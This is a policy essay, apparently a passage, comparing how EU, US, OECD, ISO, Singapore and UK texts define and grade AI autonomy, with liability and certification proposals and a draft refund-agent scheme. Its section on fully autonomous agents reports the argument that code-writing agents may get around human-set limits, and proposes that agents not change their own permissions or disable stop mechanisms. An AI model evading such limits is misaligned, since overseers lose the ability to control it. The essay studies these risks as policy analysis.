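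The guidelines describe only the two ends of the range, fully manual and fully autonomous. The phrase "varying levels" therefore shows that the definition covers nearly the whole range, but a company can't use it to work out where its own system belongs. Because the definition uses the words "designed to operate", it tests assigned autonomy, so a programmer who approves every request without reading it doesn't change the coding agent's legal status.

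The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court might have to consider a small difference in wording, since the recital requires "some degree" of independence but one paragraph of the guidelines requires "some reasonable degree".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also says in its definition that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy". The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, describes arrangements ranging "from fully autonomous to fully manual". Osmond and Jego quote both, but regard such levels as a fallacy.

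US federal law has an older definition of AI, which, unlike the EU's, treats autonomy as one of several ways to qualify rather than a requirement. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2018 defence act that lists five kinds of AI. The first includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". A system needs to fit only one of the five descriptions, so the word "significant" does not divide AI systems into grades of autonomy. Another description covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like planning or communication, so the coding agent qualifies even if a programmer checks every command.

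### No separate category for agents

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. It adds that the term "AI agent" has no legal definition and that its thinking on agents is still preliminary.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It added a list of codes that show which kinds of AI an inspection body is qualified to assess. One code is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But another code covers generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models, which would include most language-model agents. The code that names agentic AI may therefore not apply to the coding agent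 if it is read literally.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, instead distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". According to Osmond and Jego, it uses "agentic AI" only for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. The coding agent would then be an "AI agent" but not "agentic AI" unless it delegated work to other agents. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools can pursue a goal by itself. Their objection is persuasive if the purpose is to identify risk, because one agent with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than ten that can only read files.

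### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures for high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build these measures into the system or identify them for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to carry out.

Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applications, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The first product ranks applicants for a recruiter, and the second rejects them automatically. The second presumably needs stronger oversight, but Article 14 doesn't specify how much. One company might have a recruiter approve every rejection, while another audits 50 rejections a month and argues that this is commensurate. Without defined levels, an inspector would have to judge each arrangement individually.

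Article 14 is more specific about what overseers must be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

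This list includes the information and authority that the refund supervisor needed, but not enough time for each case or a reason to refuse.

The requirement for a safe state is useful because it goes beyond an off switch. For example, a high-risk system that moved records between databases would need a way to finish or undo the current change before it stopped.

The most precise rule in Article 14 specifies who must review what and when, without using levels. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Each must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". National or EU law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. Because the rule is so specific, an inspector could check compliance from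 a log of decisions.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems meant to work largely without people. They think the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterward. An agent that chooses its own steps and adapts over a long task fits neither assumption well.

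Article 14 leaves some room for such agents because it requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use, not that they approve each action. An agent that alerts an engineer and waits might comply. A high-risk agent that runs all night with nobody available to respond seems less likely to.

### Why an autonomous agent may not be high-risk

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, regardless of how autonomous they are. An AI system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for particular uses in eight listed areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk.

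In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and managed the inventory. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a later version of the experiment, the agent lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Claude had considerable autonomy over the business, but running a vending machine isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses. Software that only ranks job applicants for a recruiter could be high-risk, even though it takes no action itself. This choice is defensible, since a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job, while a badly run vending machine mostly loses its owner money. But it means that an agent can't become high-risk just by gaining autonomy. The Act's reference to a "level of autonomy" affects the oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

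### The autonomy of a general-purpose model

The Act uses autonomy differently for general-purpose models, which companies build into many products. The Commission can designate such a model as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce its dangers. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data and number of users. Another criterion covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access.

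Here autonomy is a capability of the model rather than a feature of one deployment. The Commission would presumably have to assess what the model can do without help, which is closer to what a time horizon or an assisted evaluation measures. That makes sense for a model that thousands of companies may use in different ways, but it differs from the "level of autonomy" that a company must consider when it designs oversight for one product.

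Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but it gives no figure or unit for autonomy. The Commission nevertheless says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. The decision rests on an overall assessment of the criteria, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, so a developer can't work out in advance how much autonomy would lead to designation.

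### Which EU duties apply now

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The original dates for the high-risk rules come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The other dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

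| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for the listed uses, including Article 14 |
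| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The definition of an AI system, the criteria for designating general-purpose models and the transparency rules are therefore already in use. Under the transparency rules, a chatbot must generally make clear that it isn't a person. This duty applies to the service voice agent whether it can pay refunds or only read out opening hours.

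The delay may last longer for some products. If a company releases a high-risk system before the new deadline, the rules will apply only if the company significantly changes the system's design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could be exempt from Article 14 for years, although agents change so often that many probably won't stay exempt for long.

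### Scales that define the grades

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), a guide for policymakers, defines four grades of "action autonomy":

- With no action autonomy, the system can't act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it.
- With low autonomy, the system acts "if the human agrees".
- With medium autonomy, it acts "unless the human vetoes".
- With high autonomy, it acts "without human involvement".

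The framework matches the last three grades to having a human in, on and out of the loop, so it has the same difficulty in deciding what counts as one action. The overnight agent, for example, could have high autonomy for each change and low autonomy for the finished batch. Still, the framework separates its grades by a person's power to prevent an action, which an inspector can often check.

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, has seven levels similar to those for driving. At level 1 the system assists an operator, and at level 2 some of its functions are fully automated while an outside agent stays in control. At level 3 it performs a specific job while someone is "ready to take over when necessary". At level 4 it does parts of its mission without intervention, and at level 5 it does the whole mission without intervention.

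The ISO standard reserves the word "autonomy" for level 6, at which a system can change its own goals or intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight", and classes everything below that as automation. An overnight agent that finishes its whole job without help would have high autonomy under the OECD framework but would only be fully automated under the ISO standard, because its owner still sets its goal. A contract that required a supplier to declare any "autonomous" system would therefore cover this agent under the OECD definition but not under the ISO one.

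The ISO distinction would also be hard to apply at the top of the scale. Agents already choose intermediate goals, and many ordinary agents might reach level 6 if that counts as changing a goal, but very few would if only changes to the owner's original goal count.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework specifically for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as being for agents "capable of autonomous planning, reasoning and action". That description excludes the advice chatbot, which can reason about a tenancy agreement but can't act. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, explains that the framework is guidance and recommends measures to organisations that deploy agents.

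For the agents the framework does cover, autonomy is one of several risks to assess. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) lists it alongside connections to other systems, the sensitivity of the data and the chance that one failure will cause others. Organisations should then assign responsibility to particular people and set "approval checkpoints". The list of risks resembles a profile more than a single scale, and it could distinguish an agent that reads public web pages all night from one that edits medical records all night.

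A US Senate bill would also distinguish agents from systems that only answer a single prompt, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Chatbot laws in US states

US state lawmakers have mostly focused on a conversation's purpose and its effect on the user. Gluck and Fryc sorted the definitions in state and federal proposals, some of which have become law, into those for chatbots in general, companion chatbots and mental-health chatbots. None of these categories depends on how far a system can act without a person.

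The broadest definitions of a chatbot cover anything that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service programs that follow a script. Narrower ones require a system to accept open-ended input and produce answers that nobody wrote beforehand. Bills in Utah and Nebraska instead use signs of risk, including human-like responses, likely use by children and at least a million monthly users.

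Laws on companion chatbots show why the choice of test matters:

- California's SB 243 covers systems that are capable of simulating a social relationship, however the company markets them.
- New York's law looks at behaviour, such as remembering earlier conversations and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.
- The proposed federal GUARD Act looks at whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship.

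Legal definitions of a companion could classify the same low-autonomy chatbot differently. Suppose the advice chatbot's developer sells it as a general assistant, but a lonely user talks to it every evening. The GUARD Act's definition probably wouldn't cover it. California's might if the chatbot can sustain that kind of relationship, and New York's might if it remembers the user and asks personal questions unprompted.

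California and New York both exclude customer-service bots from their definitions of AI companions, so the service voice agent would generally be outside these laws even if it could pay out thousands of pounds. The exclusion is reasonable in laws about emotional dependence, but reusing the definitions in a law about agents would leave out some of the systems with the most power to act.

### Limits on AI therapy and a pilot for prescriptions

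Laws on AI therapy come closer to regulating autonomy because they assign certain decisions to a licensed professional. Illinois HB 1806, passed in 2025, allows therapists to use AI for administrative work, but not to let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

Illinois requires a human in the loop for the plan and bans AI from the conversation. On the three-stage scale for AI in psychotherapy, the law allows the assistive stage and part of the collaborative stage, but rules out the autonomous stage. Its effect is clearer than that of a rule against "autonomous therapy" because it specifies the tasks. Gluck and Fryc found bills in several other states that follow the Illinois model, some of which extend it to other licensed professions.

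The hard part is deciding what counts as therapy. A general advice chatbot would probably fall outside the Alabama and Oklahoma bills, whose test is what the system was built for. It could still fall under the Pennsylvania and Louisiana bills, whose test is what users reasonably believe, depending on how it talked to a distressed user.

Utah has tried reducing human review in stages. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. At launch the system could renew about 190 common medicines, but not painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The system would then renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor reviewing every one, and would refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

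The plan ties any increase in independence to a named decision, a list of medicines and a number of reviewed cases, which is much easier to check than a rise from "medium" to "high" autonomy. It also requires a separate count for each class of medicine, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets does not lead to more independence with antidepressants.

But 250 cases aren't many for detecting rare mistakes. Even if the physicians found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the usual 95% standard, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how reliably human doctors handle the same renewals. Continued checks on a random sample would help find problems that didn't appear in the first 250 cases.

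### Two test systems under each text

The table below shows how the main texts apply to the advice chatbot and the coding agent. The placements are judgements based on the assumption that both systems are general products with no listed high-risk use.

| Text | Advice chatbot | Coding agent, approvals on | Coding agent, approvals off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Covered | Covered | Covered |
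| EU high-risk rules, including Article 14 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US federal definition of 2018 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OECD action autonomy | None | Low | Medium if the programmer can veto actions in time; otherwise high |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 if the programmer is ready to take over; otherwise 4 or 5 |
| Singapore's framework | Outside | Inside | Inside, with more autonomy to assess |
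| State definitions of a chatbot | Usually covered | Covered by the broadest, but some exclude developer tools | The same |
| State definitions of a companion chatbot | Possibly covered | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The biggest difference is between Singapore's framework and the state chatbot laws. Singapore's framework covers the coding agent but not the chatbot, because only the agent can act. Many state definitions cover only the chatbot, because it is more likely to influence a vulnerable person. Each approach suits the harm it is meant to prevent, and a company that sells both products may need to follow both.

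Turning off approvals moves the coding agent up the OECD and ISO scales and adds to what a company should assess under Singapore's framework. None of these is a binding law. The agent's legal status under the EU and US definitions stays the same, even if the developer makes unattended operation the default for every user.

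## Attaching duties, liability and certificates to levels

Several groups have proposed using an AI agent's autonomy level to determine who pays when the agent causes harm, or whether a company may release it. The scales that grade agents don't have that effect in law yet.

### How British law moves responsibility away from the driver

The most detailed liability proposal is in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief written by the European think tank Interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI. The proposal is modelled on the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

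The Act's main test, the "self-driving test", doesn't use numbered levels. A vehicle passes if its makers intend a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government applies the test for particular places and circumstances, so the same car could pass on motorways and fail in city centres.

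If a car passes the test, the government can authorise it. The authorisation must identify the feature and state how it turns on and off, where and when it meets the test, and which of two modes it has. In "user-in-charge" mode, a person sits where they could take control but isn't driving. In "no-user-in-charge" mode, nobody has to be in that position, and regulations can make a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

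The person in charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. They could still be guilty of an offence because of their own condition, such as being drunk. Their protection also ends if the car prompts them to take over and they don't do so within the time allowed. But if the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of response, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still protects them from liability for what results.

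A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", has to make sure the car continues to pass the test. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A separate 2018 law, which Interface also describes, covers compensation. The insurer pays the injured person promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

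Most of this is still untested. The law firm CMS expects the 2024 Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Five levels of liability for agents

Interface would grade agents by how broad their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can use outside tools. The levels would guide courts in tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without a contract. Most tort claims depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, but under strict liability a company pays even if it was careful.

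| Level | Who would mainly be liable | Would strict liability be suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user | Probably not |
| 3 | The user, though the brief's summary already starts the shift here | Probably not |
| 4 | Increasingly the developer | It depends on built-in checks, such as approval for payments |
| 5 | The developer, to a greater extent | Possibly |

"Developer" here includes anyone who builds part of the agent, such as the model or the harness. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

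The proposal addresses what the philosopher Andreas Matthias calls the "responsibility gap". *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) explains that this gap appears when an AI system acts in ways its maker couldn't foresee and its user didn't direct, so that neither seems responsible. Interface would assign liability to whoever was best placed to control the agent.

Interface also expects the levels to improve products, because developers who want less liability would add approvals and other controls. But a developer could move its agent from level 5 to level 3 just by adding an approval button, which would leave most of the liability with the user. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the button would do much more to reduce the developer's liability than to prevent harm.

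Interface admits several limits. Agents work in a less bounded domain than cars, nobody has a reliable way to measure their levels, and there is no evidence yet of how well the British rules work. There is also no authorisation regime for agents, so users must take more care in choosing an agent. And if less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents, believing themselves "off the hook" for the damage.

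The lack of an authorisation regime is probably the most serious of these limits. British law protects the person in charge of a self-driving car because the government has first concluded that the car can drive safely without anyone watching. Giving up control isn't enough, since someone who falls asleep at the wheel of an ordinary car remains liable. Without a similar finding for the overnight agent, its owner shouldn't escape liability just because they were asleep.

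Interface concludes that neither users nor developers should escape responsibility completely. That is sensible, but it means an agent's autonomy level can't determine who pays. A court would still have to consider how carefully the owner chose the agent and what the developer disclosed about it.

The Act's concept of an authorised self-driving entity may be easier to borrow. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for robots and other AI systems that act physically, suggests that lawmakers define a similar entity to make responsibility clear. A company could register as the entity responsible for an agent's deployment without anyone having to agree on the agent's level. An injured customer would then know whom to contact.

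### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, a form of approval that could partly fill the gap. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given a particular combination of model, instructions and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

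The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests. It might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.
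4. If the results support the case, the body issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.

The certificate covers the user's role, not the quality of the agent's work. A buyer would learn from an L3 certificate that the agent consults its user, but not whether it asks good questions. The certificate could still support a separate argument that the agent is safe for some high-stakes job.

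A new tool can invalidate the certificate because it creates situations that nobody tested. For example, a coding agent that can now change a database must also recognise which changes require approval. A new environment can also invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where it and its user may divide the work differently. In either case, the developer would have to apply again, though the outside body could review minor updates faster.

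### Products that change every week

If a full assessment takes three weeks and the developer releases an update every Monday, the certified version is three updates old when the certificate arrives. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes an especially strict rule, under which any change to the code, the model or the formal description of the business cancels the certificate. Under that rule, a product with weekly updates would almost never have a valid certificate unless the developer delayed updates, including security fixes.

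Faster reviews for minor updates would help, but minor updates are hard to identify. Changing one sentence of an agent's instructions from "ask before deleting" to "avoid unnecessary questions" could matter more than replacing thousands of lines of code. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) leaves open whether a new model would need only a reissued certificate or a full new assessment. It also finds no formal procedure for suspending an agent's certificate or for deciding what the agent may do during a suspension.

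An agent can change without an update. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists persistent memory and learned skills among the things that can alter an agent. It also points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent stays the same. For example, an agent might still have permission to email a supplier that the company no longer trusts.

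*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, calls this the static certification problem, since a machine may be substantially different 90 days after its assessment. It proposes that authorisation should depend on current performance and lapse when the evidence no longer supports it. The British rules for cars similarly require the responsible company to make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test.

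Certificates could probably work for frequently updated products if they treated technical limits and behaviour separately. A limit that software enforces outside the model, such as a £50 cap on refunds, stays in place when the model changes. An assessor could certify the cap for a year and check that updates don't change it. A claim that the agent consults its user when it should depends on the model and its instructions, so the developer would have to retest it after every change to either. Automated tests could do much of the retesting overnight, but only for situations that somebody had thought to include.

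### The case against fully autonomous agents

For the highest level, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop altogether. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

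1. As autonomy rises, people give up more control over what the system does.
2. Many risks grow as a result. Mistakes can build on each other, and actions that seem safe separately can combine to cause harm.
3. An agent that can write and run any code may get around the limits that people set for it. At lower levels, developers still control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block communication with outsiders.
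4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks, while partly autonomous systems offer a better balance.

They illustrate the danger with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error.

The example strongly supports human checks on nuclear weapons, where one mistake could kill millions. It is much less relevant to an agent that sorts photographs on a disconnected computer. The analysis of the 14 values also doesn't estimate how large or likely each risk is. It marks more autonomy as bringing both benefits and risks for five of the values, including efficiency and assistance, so "no clear benefit" seems too strong. The exceptions that Feng and colleagues make for L5 agents, such as those in sealed environments, also count against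 that claim.

Another problem is that Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy inconsistently. In their text, fully autonomous agents can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels leaves out that condition. In a sandbox with approvals on, the coding agent would therefore count as fully autonomous under the table but not under the text.

That difference determines how much a ban would cover. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in use, which may be true of agents without any limits. But agents that write and run code are already widely used. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

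Mitchell and colleagues also argue that even a very capable general AI should remain under some human control, in reply to people who hope that fully autonomous AI could correct human errors or help solve problems such as hunger. Their argument is more persuasive if control includes limits people set in advance, because in Anthropic's test an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It best supports a narrower rule, that no agent should be able to change its own permissions or disable the means of stopping it. An inspector could test whether an agent complies, and the rule wouldn't outlaw ordinary coding tools.

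### Anthropic's advice not to mandate approvals

Anthropic advised lawmakers in February 2026 that it was too early to require particular forms of interaction. It argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company preferred rules based on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Its evidence was that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often.

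Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, because compulsory approvals would make its agents slower and less useful to customers. The company also collected the data itself, and its logs can't show how closely users were watching. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

Still, the narrower claim about approving every action is probably right, and Green's independent review of government algorithms supports it.

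Anthropic's alternative is too vague to enforce as it stands. A company could say that its staff are "in a position to intervene" because they have a stop button, even if they never look at the screen. Lawmakers could make it testable by requiring the company to plant dangerous actions and report how many its overseers stop in time. Companies could then choose between approvals, live monitoring and automatic checks, but they would have to show that their choice works.

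The advice also shouldn't rule out compulsory approval for rare, serious actions. A reviewer who sees two large payments a day has more time for each than someone who sees 200 commands. The law would still have to require that reviewers get enough information and time to decide properly.

### What a graded definition needs

These proposals and the British law suggest seven requirements for a definition that assigns duties by degree of autonomy.

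| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | How British law handles it for cars |
|---|---|---|
| A stated unit | A company can describe approval of a whole night's work as approval of each action | It authorises a particular feature |
| Observable criteria | Each company grades itself by its own intentions | The car must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it |
| A named overseer | A customer or a child may count as the human check | It distinguishes the person in charge, the responsible company and any licensed operator |
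| A domain and a fallback | The agent's duties don't say what should happen in an unexpected situation | The authorisation states places and circumstances, and the car must cope if nobody takes over |
| A rule for changes | An old assessment covers a different system | The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| Resistance to relabelling | A new name or an unused button avoids a duty | It restricts marketing terms and forbids misleading descriptions |
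| A reason for each boundary | Companies spend money on distinctions that protect nobody | The driver's liability changes because nobody expects them to watch the road |

Levels should usually be assigned to an action or task in a particular deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise from how people use agents. The service voice agent, for instance, could have one level for issuing refunds and another for changing a customer's address.

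Restricting words can prevent some relabelling. The *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* list eight terms, including "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving". From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to people in the UK may use these terms only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as self-driving, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Terms for single features, such as "autonomous emergency braking", are still allowed if they don't suggest that the whole car drives itself.

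A company can also rename a product without changing it. Tesla now calls its FSD system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026). The new name more accurately describes a system that needs a driver, but a regulator would still have to examine what the car does. A definition for agents should likewise depend on whether the user can stop any of the agent's actions, even if the company calls that user an "approver".

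Each boundary between levels should also mark a point where people need different protection. If two neighbouring levels lead to the same duties, lawmakers might as well merge them. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which studies agents that use people's accounts on their behalf, argues that certification should become stricter when an agent moves from processing information to taking action, and stricter again if the action is irreversible or involves significant money.

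### A draft for the service voice agent

The following draft applies these requirements to refunds. The amounts and times are invented.

| Grade | What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | An employee approves the refund before payment | Give reviewers the claim, the order history and enough time, and test them with planted false claims |
| Cancellable | The refund waits for two hours, and an employee can cancel it | Have someone on duty who reviews refunds throughout the wait, and test them in the same way |
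| Immediate | The money leaves before an employee could stop it | Limit each refund to £50 and the daily total to £2,000, and audit a sample every week |

The duties change between "approved" and "cancellable" because a cancellable payment goes out unless someone cancels it, so a mistaken payment can go through when an employee is absent. They change again at "immediate" because nobody can prevent a mistaken payment, so the limits have to contain the loss.

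The rest of the definition would read roughly like this:

- **Unit:** One refund. All payments for the same order count together.
- **Criteria:** The payment log determines the grade. Human review counts only if the reviewers stop at least 80% of planted false claims.
- **Overseer:** The shift supervisor whose name appears in the log. The customer never counts as the overseer.
- **Domain:** Refunds of up to £200 on the company's own orders, within 90 days of delivery.
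- **Fallback:** If a claim is outside the domain or the payment system fails, the agent stops the payment, records the claim and tells the caller when a person will reply. Each refund has one reference number, so a second attempt can't pay it twice.
- **Changes:** The company repeats a fixed set of test claims after any change to the model, instructions or tools. If the agent fails, every refund needs approval until it passes. New tools and higher limits need a fresh assessment before use.

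The grade can depend on the time of day. A £40 refund claimed at 2 pm is cancellable because a supervisor is reviewing refunds until 8 pm. If the customer claims it at 9 pm, the refund is immediate, because the money leaves at 11 pm, when nobody is on duty. The company could accept the stricter duties for immediate refunds or hold evening payments until a supervisor has had two hours to review them the next morning.

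Counting payments by order also stops the agent from getting around the £50 limit for immediate payment by splitting a refund. Two payments of £45 for the same order count as one £90 refund, which is over the limit.

The test needs enough planted claims to show whether reviewers meet the 80% standard. If they stop 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 79% to 96%, so the company hasn't quite shown that they meet it. If they stop 90 out of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%, which is enough to show that they do.

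The company would compensate customers for mistakes and could then recover the cost from its software supplier if an update broke an agreed limit. A supervisor would be responsible for a bad refund only if they had enough time and information to catch it.

Spoken promises need a separate rule, because nobody can approve each sentence before the caller hears it. After *Moffatt*, the simplest rule would make the company honour any refund that the agent clearly promises within its £200 limit. To avoid that risk, the company could have the agent say only that a decision will follow.
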